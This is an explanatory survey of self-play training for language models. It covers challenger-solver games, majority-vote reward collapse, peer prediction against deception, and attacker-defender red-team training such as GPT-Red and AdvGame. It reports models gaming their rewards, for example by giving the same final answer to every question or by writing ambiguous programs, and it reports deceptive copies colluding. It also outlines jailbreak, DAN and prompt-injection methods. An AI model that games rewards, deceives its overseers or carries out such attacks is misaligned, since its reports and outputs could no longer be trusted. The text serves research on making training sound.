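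Requiring the test to give the same result each time doesn't solve the problem. The challenger can use the text of the solver's code to generate a number that looks random but is always the same for the same code. If the original program also has to pass, the challenger can write the test to detect that program and pass it. Even if the challenger can't change the tests, it could add random failures to the program and then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find them. The solver's best response would be to leave the code unchanged. Wei and colleagues note that this last challenger strategy isn't strictly dominant, because the solver could still make the program worse, though it has no reason to.

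A challenger with less freedom can stick to a narrow family of problems, which the paper calls tunnel vision. It might set only long multiplications and add digits whenever the solver improves. Or it might chain problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. Suppose the solver gets each problem right 70% of the time, so it solves a chain of four about 24% of the time. If it improves to 80% per problem, the challenger can bring the solve rate back down to about 26% by using chains of six.

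The scoring is correct in this case, and the solver does get better at multiplication at first. But it can't keep improving at one task forever, so its progress eventually stops. The challenger still gets its maximum score because it can always adjust the length, so it has no incentive to move on to other tasks. This is mode collapse, in which a player settles into a narrow set of outputs or strategies.

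These are theoretical arguments, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their challenger found such strategies. They did see a milder failure. When they simply asked the challenger to introduce bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It produced more useful bugs when told to delete substantial pieces of code or to undo past improvements recorded in the repository's history.

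They advise limiting how far the challenger can optimise. It should draw on a large and varied collection of real code or documents and stay close to how it behaved when first given its instructions. Real material also supplies knowledge that the game can't. They point out that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python but not what programmers have built with it.

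### Giving the challenger a guide

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play long enough to see a challenger go wrong. They started with 3,323 mathematical statements written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. All the players began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write such proofs.

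In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every statement. For each statement it has never proved, the challenger writes a simpler one that should help, and the solver tries to prove that too. A third copy of the model, the guide, rates the new statement. The challenger's reward is

(reward for difficulty) × (reward from the guide).

The first factor is zero if the solver never proves the statement, or if the statement is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it is 1 − s. The guide scores relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the statement has unnecessary assumptions. Its reward is

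relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with negative totals raised to zero. A relevant statement with a simple conclusion might get 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If complexity is 3 or 4, the guide's reward is automatically zero, and because the two factors are multiplied, the challenger then earns nothing however well it has judged the difficulty.

Without the guide, the challenger began to write long conclusions that joined several claims with "or". More than 80% of its statements eventually took this form, compared with under 10% of the original statements, and its conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the originals. The solver could prove more of these statements than of those written under the guide, so it had more to train on, but it solved fewer of the original problems. This resembles the tunnel vision that Wei and colleagues describe, except that the challenger added clauses rather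 than digits.

Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the share of original problems solved at least once. The curve levels off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. This difference is small, given that the fitted ceiling varied by about 1.1 points when they refitted the curve on random halves of the data. Showing the challenger an unsolved problem seems to matter more. When they removed both the unsolved problems and the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems, whereas the full method's ceiling was 7% higher. Freezing the challenger gave a result in between, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of statement the challenger could write.

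After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model had trained on these problems and used about 1,900 generations on each.

The guide's instructions also reflect human judgement. During a long test run, the researchers read the challenger's statements, looked for flaws and changed the instructions to penalise those flaws. The guide stays frozen during training, but Bailey and colleagues expect that harder problems will need one that learns which statements help.

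### When the solver stops varying its answers

A challenger can also fail because the solver changes. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses less varied, since it keeps strengthening the ones that worked. In the extreme case, the solver gives the same response every time it attempts a problem, so eight attempts produce either eight successes or eight failures. The challenger gets no reward for either result, and it cannot find a problem that the solver gets right 26% of the time.

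Bailey and colleagues observed this when they trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares the answers within a group. The solver became almost deterministic, solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the challenger stopped learning. The final result was essentially the same as training with CISPO and no challenger.

Their preferred algorithm trains the solver only on correct proofs, and only for problems it solves in at most half of its attempts. With this rule, the solver's responses stayed varied and the challenger kept finding problems of medium difficulty. The researchers suggest that CISPO could also work with a reward for variety or a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

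### How much models improved, and for how long

The table gives results for three of the systems, in percentages. Where the researchers included a model trained on human-written problems or instructions, the table also gives its results for comparison.

| System and model | Test | Before | After | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Coding and mathematics | 40.2 | 50.4 | 48.6 |
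| Absolute Zero, Llama-3.1-8B | Coding and mathematics | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| Search Self-play, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Seven sets of factual questions | 41.5 | 49.5 | – |
| Language Self-Play, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Wins against the original model | 33.3 | 40.6 | 40.9 |

The model that scored 48.6 was trained on 57,000 human-written problems and started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B instead of the coding version. Zhao and colleagues also found that larger models gained more, with the 3B coding model improving by 5.7 points and the 14B one by 13.2. Most of the 7B coding model's improvement was in mathematics, where it gained 15.2 points, compared with 5.0 in coding. The starting model may explain part of these gains, since some Qwen models improve at mathematics even under random rewards, and Llama gained only 3.2 points overall.

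How much Search Self-play helps also depends on the starting model. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no training in following instructions, rose from 22.3% to 48.7%. It ended slightly below the instruction-trained version in the table, so much of its gain probably came from learning to follow instructions and use the search tool. Search-R1, a model already trained for search, gained only 1.8 points.

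Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 7.5 in general reasoning. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.8 points in general reasoning after three rounds.

Self-Play SWE-RL has the strongest comparison with human data. Wei and colleagues trained one version of a 32B coding model by self-play and another on human-written bug descriptions with matching tests, using the same repositories for both. The self-play version was ahead throughout training. Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software problems. Both benchmarks rely on written bug descriptions, which the self-play solver had never seen in training. But human programmers had written the repositories and their existing tests.

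Most of these runs were short. Self-Play SWE-RL trained for 150 steps and Search Self-play for 150 to 200. In Absolute Zero, the 3B model seemed to level off by about 200 steps on tasks like those it trained on, while the 7B and 14B models were still improving. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on images it generates itself, reports that average accuracy rose from 50.7% to 54.1% after three rounds and 56.6% after five. Gains at the end of a short run don't show whether the challenger would keep finding useful problems. Bailey and colleagues trained for over 200 rounds, and the gap in solved problems between their method and ordinary reinforcement learning remained. Their fitted curve implies that about a third of the problems would stay unsolved however long training continued, though some of these may be false statements that the researchers didn't remove.

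## Why does self-graded play drift towards agreed but wrong answers?

When no program can check the answers to self-made problems, a solver can grade its own answers by how often they agree. R-Zero uses a majority vote, which rewards only the most common answer. A smoother version rewards each answer in proportion to its share of the vote, so an answer that appears in k of n samples gets a reward of k/n. Neither version compares the answer with anything outside the model.

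### How a wrong majority wins

Suppose the solver answers a question 16 times, giving the same wrong answer 12 times and the right answer four times. Each wrong answer earns 12/16 = 0.75 and each right one 4/16 = 0.25. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.625, which leaves an advantage of +0.125 for the wrong answers and −0.375 for the right ones. The update therefore makes the wrong answer more common. Repeated updates might go like this:

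| Wrong and right answers | Reward for wrong | Reward for right | Average reward | Advantage of wrong | Advantage of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 14 and 2 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.781 | +0.094 | −0.656 |
| 16 and 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 | – |

Once all 16 answers agree, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing more from the question. By then the average reward has risen from 0.625 to 1, while accuracy has fallen from 25% to zero. The acceptance gap for the agreement reward started at 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on this question, and a negative gap means the reward favours wrong answers. Rewarding answers that match the majority vote has the same effect here. When the group contains only two different answers, the agreement and majority-vote rewards give identical updates after GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

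The right answer can win with less than half the votes if it is the most common answer. If the 12 wrong answers had all been different, each would have earned 1/16, or about 0.06, and the right answer would have won with 0.25. Grading by agreement works well when samples make different mistakes, as they often do with arithmetic slips, and badly when many samples make the same mistake.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, on a single question, majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) extends the point to other rewards a model computes from its own outputs, such as its confidence. These rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences, which helps if its confident answers tend to be right and reinforces its errors if they don't.

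In a challenger-solver loop, the questions also get harder over time, which makes the majority vote less reliable. *Beyond Uncertainty* cites figures from R-Zero, where the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds.

### One answer for every question

Over a long run, a model rewarded for agreeing with itself can learn to give the same answer almost regardless of the question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on existing mathematics problems, sampling 32 answers to each. At first, its accuracy on new problems rose about as fast as with correct labels. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-level problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of training with labels. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward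 jumped, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question, because its answers then always match. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example in which a smaller Qwen model had to work out how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. It correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Both responses earned the full reward of 1.

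Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training before the collapse, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. This reintroduces a few ground-truth labels.

Self-graded training succeeds early on even though many majority answers are wrong from the start. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a single wrong vote does little damage because each update combines many questions. With 64 to 128 questions in a batch, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, yet the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

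In their analysis, the effect of label errors depends on whether the errors push the model in a common direction. They measured this by the similarity between updates based on corrupted labels and updates based on correct ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity stayed at about 1 when they flipped 20% of the labels at random, but fell to 0.29 when they flipped the same share according to response length. Majority-vote errors behaved like the random flips.

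These training runs lasted only about 20 steps. On MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct labels raised it to 84.5%. The analysis is still compatible with the later collapse. Once a model learns to answer 0 to everything, it makes the same error on many questions, so the errors no longer cancel out.

### What happens when the model also writes the problems

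Shafayat's and Wilson's experiments used human-written problems. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied agreement rewards in a full challenger-solver loop and asked whether the reward or the choice of training problems matters more. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, played both roles. The challenger wrote short Python programs and the solver had to predict their output, as in one of Absolute Zero's tasks.

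The solver's reward was either 1 for giving the true output, found by running the program, or the agreement share k/n, with n = 16. The challenger earned 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight fresh attempts. The researchers checked those attempts against either the true output or the output the challenger claimed its program would give.

They also switched on and off a data gate that filtered the self-generated problems. The gate worked much like Absolute Zero's filter, admitting only programs that gave the same output on two runs. With the gate off, anything in the right format got through.

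As a control, Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language that they had made up, with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. The model could not have seen it before, and each valid program has exactly one output, a whole number. These are the accuracies on test problems after training:

| Challenger judged by | Solver rewarded for | Gate | Python | Control language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
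| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | *0.14* | *0.53* |

With the gate on, rewarding agreement in Python worked almost as well as checking against the true output. With the gate off, every Python run collapsed, including the two that rewarded the solver for the true output. The same pattern appeared on tests that involved predicting a program's input or writing code.

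The runs that rewarded agreement collapsed as Shafayat and colleagues had described. Within about 200 steps, the solver's samples agreed almost completely and were almost always wrong, so the average agreement reward exceeded the solver's true accuracy by nearly 1, the largest possible difference.

The runs that rewarded the true output failed for another reason. Without the gate, the challenger wrote programs whose output changes from run to run. For example, a Python program that prints a set of words can list them in a different order each time. The solver can't predict which of the possible outputs was recorded as correct. The challenger's reward also encourages such programs because it has no penalty for problems the solver never gets right, so an unpredictable program earns close to the maximum.

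Pu and colleagues conclude that these ambiguous programs made the reward uninformative. That explains why the solver stopped learning, but it is a weaker explanation for why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero.

The control language can't produce ambiguous programs, so the gate is less necessary there. The two ungated runs with true-output rewards stayed close to the starting accuracy of 0.53, but the two with agreement rewards still fell well below it. Rewarding agreement can therefore cause a collapse even when each problem has a single correct answer. The improvements with the gate on are less certain. Each of these scores comes from 150 problems and has a standard error of about four points, so a rise from 0.53 to 0.60 could partly be chance.

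### Why access to the truth sped up the collapse

When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, judging the challenger by true outputs made the collapse faster in Python. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that judging the challenger this way leads it to write clean, well-structured programs, and that the solver's samples agree on an answer more easily for these than for messy ones. The solver gets no reward for being right, so the cleaner programs only help it reach agreement sooner.

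The results from the control language fit this explanation less well. Accuracy fell to 0.38 when the challenger was judged by true outputs, but to 0.18 when it was judged by its own claims. Access to true outputs may speed up the collapse in one setting and make it less severe in another.

### Letting some bad programs through

Pu and colleagues then gradually loosened the gate by admitting a random share of the programs it would normally reject. They did this in Python with the configuration that used the least outside information, which rewarded the solver for agreement and judged the challenger by its own claims.

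| Share of rejected programs let through | Accuracy on new output-prediction problems |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The problem first showed up in training. With a 5% leak, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, so a developer who watched only the test score would have missed it. The damage took even longer to show in the average score over several kinds of test problem. At a 40% leak, that average was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the model could no longer do the task it was training on.

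The timing of the leak may matter too. When the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak, accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the strict run. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where a 5% leak from the beginning barely lowered accuracy, so some of the difference may be variation between runs.

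Pu and colleagues compare these results with Rad and colleagues' finding that learning fails only when the acceptance gap (the acceptance rate for valid items minus the rate for invalid ones) falls below zero. Training collapsed here even though the filter admitted all valid programs and 40% of invalid ones, a gap of 0.6. Pu and colleagues think bad problems amplify the noise by changing what the challenger writes next. But the comparison is loose, because Rad and colleagues' result concerns the scorer that judges answers, while the 0.6 gap describes the filter that admits problems. Answers here were scored by agreement, which can have a negative gap even when the filter's gap is positive.

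Self-play without answer labels can still use outside information. In the third row of the table of configurations, accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.67 even though no reward depended on the true output. But a Python interpreter had run each program twice before the model could train on it. This check established that the program had a repeatable output, without revealing that output to the solver. It probably helped the right answers match each other while the wrong ones varied.

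However, the gate can't maintain the supply of problems. Late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the challenger's proposals qualified for training, partly because they also had to be of suitable difficulty. In the run with true-output rewards for both players, progress slowed after step 160 and stopped at around step 440, once the solver had exhausted the stored problems. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems.

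### Other solvers and human examples

Rephrasing questions can make it harder for a model to score well with consistent but wrong answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a reworded version. With this method, the accuracy of the majority answer stayed stable, whereas it fell sharply under ordinary majority voting. The method makes the collapse less likely but doesn't remove the incentive for it, because a model that answered 0 to everything would still give matching answers.

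*Beyond Uncertainty* brings in a second model family. It sends each of the challenger's questions to three solvers: a trained Qwen3-4B model, the same model with more random sampling, and Llama-3.2-3B. Each gives ten answers, and its most common one becomes its vote. The disagreement reward is the entropy of the three votes, a measure of how spread out they are, divided by its maximum, log 3. It is 0 if all three agree and 1 if all differ. For a two-to-one split, it is

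−(⅔ log ⅔ + ⅓ log ⅓) / log 3 ≈ 0.58.

Suppose both Qwen solvers answer "A" all ten times and Llama answers "B" all ten times. R-Zero's reward, computed from one Qwen solver, would be zero because that solver always gives the same answer. The disagreement reward is 0.58, so it still rewards the challenger for questions that the Qwen model may consistently get wrong.

Average accuracy on three sets of competition mathematics rose from 44.35% with R-Zero to 45.69% with the new method, while accuracy on easier word problems fell by 0.6 points. The new method also had an extra round of challenger training, which may account for some of the gain. *Beyond Uncertainty* tests only that one round, so it doesn't show whether disagreement prevents drift over several rounds. The solver still learns from majority-vote labels, and the other solvers affect which questions it sees but don't correct its answers.

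Human examples can correct agreed but wrong answers. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the challenger gets zero to five human-written examples each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mix of human and synthetic questions that it gets right 30% to 70% of the time. The method takes its human examples from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

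| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human examples | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| With 1% of the human examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| With 5% of the human examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, trained on all of them | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Adding a 1% sample of human examples, about 2,300, raised R-Zero's score on the larger model by 1.4 points. The examples also kept the length and variety of the challenger's questions steady. Without them, in the R-Zero run, a measure of variety in wording fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps, then recovered mainly because the questions had become extremely long. However, the solver trained for only 100 steps, and 5% of WebInstruct is still more than 11,000 examples.

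### Paying for informative agreement

Economists faced a similar problem when they wanted honest reports that nobody could check, such as product reviews. Their solution, peer prediction, scores a report by how much it helps to predict someone else's report, so matching the other report isn't enough to score well.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to language models. Several models, the participants, answer a question. A separate and possibly much weaker model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is before and after seeing another's. The participant whose answer the expert has just seen, called the source, earns

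log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The score is positive if the source's answer made the target's answer less surprising, zero if it made no difference, and negative if it misled the expert.

For a small example with invented numbers, take two reviewers who label programs "bug" or "fine". Each honest reviewer reports a bug in 10% of programs. When one reports a bug, the other does so 60% of the time. If both say "bug", each earns log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, using natural logarithms. If both say "fine", each earns only log(0.956/0.9) = 0.06, because that was likely anyway. If they differ, each earns −0.81. The table gives the average results when the expert keeps using these probabilities:

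| Behaviour | Reports that match | Average score of the first reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 92% | 0.09 |
| First always says "fine", second honest | 90% | −0.03 |
| Both always say "fine" | 100% | 0.06 |
| Both always say "bug" | 100% | 1.79 |

A reward for matching would favour the reviewers who always say "fine" over the honest ones, while the peer-prediction score ranks the honest ones higher. But the peer-prediction score fails in the last row, where both reviewers always say "bug", the rarer label. If the expert learned this pattern, it would expect "bug" and the score would be log 1 − log 1 = 0. An expert that doesn't learn keeps giving a score of 1.79 to a report that contains no information about the program.

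Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives any player a higher expected payoff. The proof assumes that the participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, and it counts the expert as a player rewarded for accurate predictions. A second theorem relaxes the assumption of shared beliefs if there are many participants and experts. Honest reporting here means giving one's own answer, so the theorem does not protect against a mistake that all the models believe.

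To test the method, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert, SmolLM-135M, was about 60 times smaller than the Llama model. Peer prediction also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that hadn't first been trained on deceptive answers, so the experiment is evidence that peer prediction can restore honesty, but not that it can teach a model new answers.

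How well the scores track correctness depends on the subject. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Using a larger expert didn't help. For individual answers, the correlation was 0.19 with an expert of half a billion parameters and −0.16 with one of seven billion. Qiu and colleagues argue that a strong expert needs the source's report less because it can work out the answer alone.

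Other papers build on the same idea. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a related score, the Bayesian Truth Serum, as a GRPO reward to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) has several models evaluate another model's answers, without changing any model's parameters. It proves that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for each evaluator, which is a stronger guarantee than a Nash equilibrium.

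Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models from different families answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They treated the last answer as the group's and calculated how much each earlier response helped to predict it. Less informative responses got larger updates, which they describe as correcting those responses. But the published formula trains each model on its own response, so a larger update makes an uninformative response more likely. Average accuracy still rose by 2.2 to 4.3 points on three sets of mathematics problems, so the source of the gains is unclear.

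Collusion remains the main weakness of peer prediction. An equilibrium only ensures that no player gains by changing strategy alone, and Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover participants who deceive together. In one experiment, they told some of four Llama-3.1-8B copies to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies scored better against one or two deceivers, and the results were unclear with three.

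In self-play, the participants may all be copies of one model, and a training update changes every copy at once. They could therefore all move to the same wrong answer without any copy planning it.

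## What do attacker and defender models teach each other?

When copies of a model grade one another, they can all gain by agreeing on a wrong answer. A red-team game removes that incentive by giving two players opposed aims. The attacker earns a reward for making the defender fail, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Developers often hire people to attack a language model, then collect the attacks that work and train the model to resist them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that these collections are too small, so models soon overfit to them and stay vulnerable to an opponent who adapts.

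There are two main kinds of attack. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer wants it to refuse, for example by presenting a dangerous request as fiction. A prompt injection gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no authority to give them. It can come directly from a user who wants to override the developer's rules, or indirectly through a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else.

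Sometimes a simple program can check whether an attack worked, for instance by searching the reply for a secret number. Checking whether a jailbreak worked usually requires a classifier or a judge model.

### One round of GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an attacker model that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues describe one round of its training:

1. The training program picks a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender to carry it out.
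2. It picks the place where the attacker may write, such as one search result, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. The attacker also sees some context, usually the user's latest message.
3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the result and revises. It then submits a final version, and the program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks, some in ordinary code and some by a language model, test whether the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack gets zero reward.
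5. The program puts the attack in the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The program checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task, and computes a reward for each.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The attacker's and defender's rewards in step 6 usually aren't symmetric. If the defender spots the attack but abandons the task, neither model gets a reward. The rewards are often symmetric for direct injections that a program can check.

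The rules limit GPT-Red to what a real attacker could do. It may change one tool response or a few unimportant files, but not the user's configuration files. The trial runs in step 3 help it use this limited access well. In a test with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over successive queries worked better than using the same number of queries on independent attempts.

OpenAI built most of the tasks by converting web search, email, coding and other tasks it already used to train its models. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI then used it to write attacks for training GPT-5.6.

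### One model or two?

Three research teams have built smaller versions of the game with open models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both roles. As attacker, it rewrites the requests it is given, trying to disguise harmful ones and make harmless ones look suspicious. As defender, it answers the rewritten requests without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

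A classifier called WildGuard then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender gains or loses one amount for the harmfulness of its reply and another for refusing or answering appropriately. The attacker gets the opposite. If both amounts are 1, the main rewards are:

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
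| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply that isn't a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Smaller bonuses reward both players for using the right format and the attacker for keeping a harmful request harmful and a harmless one harmless.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when given the right instructions is unsafe to use as a defender. Its system, AdvGame, trains two separate models. For each request, the attacker writes two versions and the defender answers each version twice. A judge model picks the better answer to each version, then compares the two versions using those winning answers.

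The updates use these preferences instead of numerical scores. For an attack x with a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, the defender's loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))]).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply's probability, relative to the original model, rises more than the rejected reply's. The attacker's loss has the same form, with two versions of the attack instead of two replies. This method is a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO).

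*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the third system, AdvGRPO. It also uses two models, but trains them with GRPO, alternating between them every ten steps. GPT-4.1 scores several qualities of their output, such as how far a reply serves the harmful aim and how helpful it is on harmless requests. The algorithm normalises each score separately before adding them up, so a score with little variation still affects the total.

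All three teams trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a defender. The table gives the percentage of attacks that drew a harmful reply before and after training. The attacks come from three fixed collections: HarmBench, WildJailbreak and DAN. DAN prompts ask a model to play a character without rules. The last column gives the percentage of suspicious-looking but harmless WildJailbreak requests that the defender answered.

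| System | Measured by | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | 27.8 → 16.1 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 99.2 → 97.9 |
| Self-RedTeam | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 → 16.8 | 69.6 → 41.1 | 36.3 → 36.3 | 100 → 98.4 |
| AdvGame | Paulus and colleagues | 31.6 → 4.7 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 100 → 94.4 |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8 → 8.1 | 85.9 → 31.7 | 39.3 → 25.7 | 99.2 → 95.6 |
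| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 18.8 → 4.7 | 85.9 → 21.2 | 39.3 → 24.0 | 99.2 → 88.8 |

The same untrained model has different starting scores because the teams used different judges, so each result is best compared with its own starting score. The second and third rows can be compared directly, and there AdvGame does much better on attacks but answers slightly fewer harmless requests. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both took their training requests from WildJailbreak, which may help them on that test.

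The four safety-trained models that Liu and colleagues tested had average relative improvements of 33% to 45% on nine safety measures. The paper's headline figure of up to 95% matches Llama-3.1-8B's result on undisguised harmful requests, where the rate of harmful replies fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation remained effective. On the 14B Qwen model, their success rate fell only from 76% to 66%, a difference of five out of 50 harmful goals.

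It is less clear which training algorithm works best. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable, and 14.9% of HarmBench attacks succeeded with their GRPO version, compared with 4.7% with DPO. But the GRPO version used scores for single replies instead of comparisons between two. When they used single-reply scores with DPO too, 14.1% of attacks succeeded, so the type of judgement may explain much of the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues later got stable runs with GRPO.

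### What would an equilibrium guarantee?

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. The proof assumes that refusing always counts as safe, and it uses a simplified zero-sum game in which the defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one.

At equilibrium, no prompt draws an unsafe reply. The defender can always score at least 0 by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could lower that average to −1 by sending only that prompt, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

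"Safe" in this theorem means that the scorer accepts the reply. If the scorer overlooks some kind of harm, a defender at equilibrium may still cause it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful defender, since one that refuses every request satisfies its conclusion. As Liu and colleagues say, the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training reaches one.

The actual training also includes bonuses that aren't part of the zero-sum game. Liu and colleagues treat these bonuses as approximate constraints and say that the theorem still applies. But the proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, and one of the constraints rules that defender out by forbidding refusals of harmless requests. At the least, the proof would need the added assumption that some permitted defender can answer harmless requests and still be safe on every prompt.

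Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium if each player can choose its output for each input separately. A neural network can't do this exactly, because changing its reply to one input affects its replies to others. Their game also penalises each model for moving away from its original behaviour. If the penalty and rewards are finite, the defender at equilibrium still has some probability, however small, of giving any harmful reply that the original model could give.

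### Does the attacker have to keep learning?

Wallace and colleagues compared three kinds of attacker in smaller experiments on direct prompt injections. The first was a fixed model that only wrote attacks, the second was a fixed model that could also test and revise them, and the third learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out tests.

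In the open experiments, defenders generally resist attacks better when they train against an attacker that keeps learning, but the benefit varies from test to test. When Paulus and colleagues taught the attacker only the output format, not how to win, 16.6% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the defender, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept learning. On HarmBench the figures were 5.1% and 4.7%. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training on a fixed set of attacks, using the 14B Qwen model and adding ordinary conversations to both. On WildJailbreak, 37.2% of attacks succeeded after self-play, compared with 50.5% after training on the fixed set. On HarmBench the figures were 6.4% and 8.4%, and on DAN both were about 10%.

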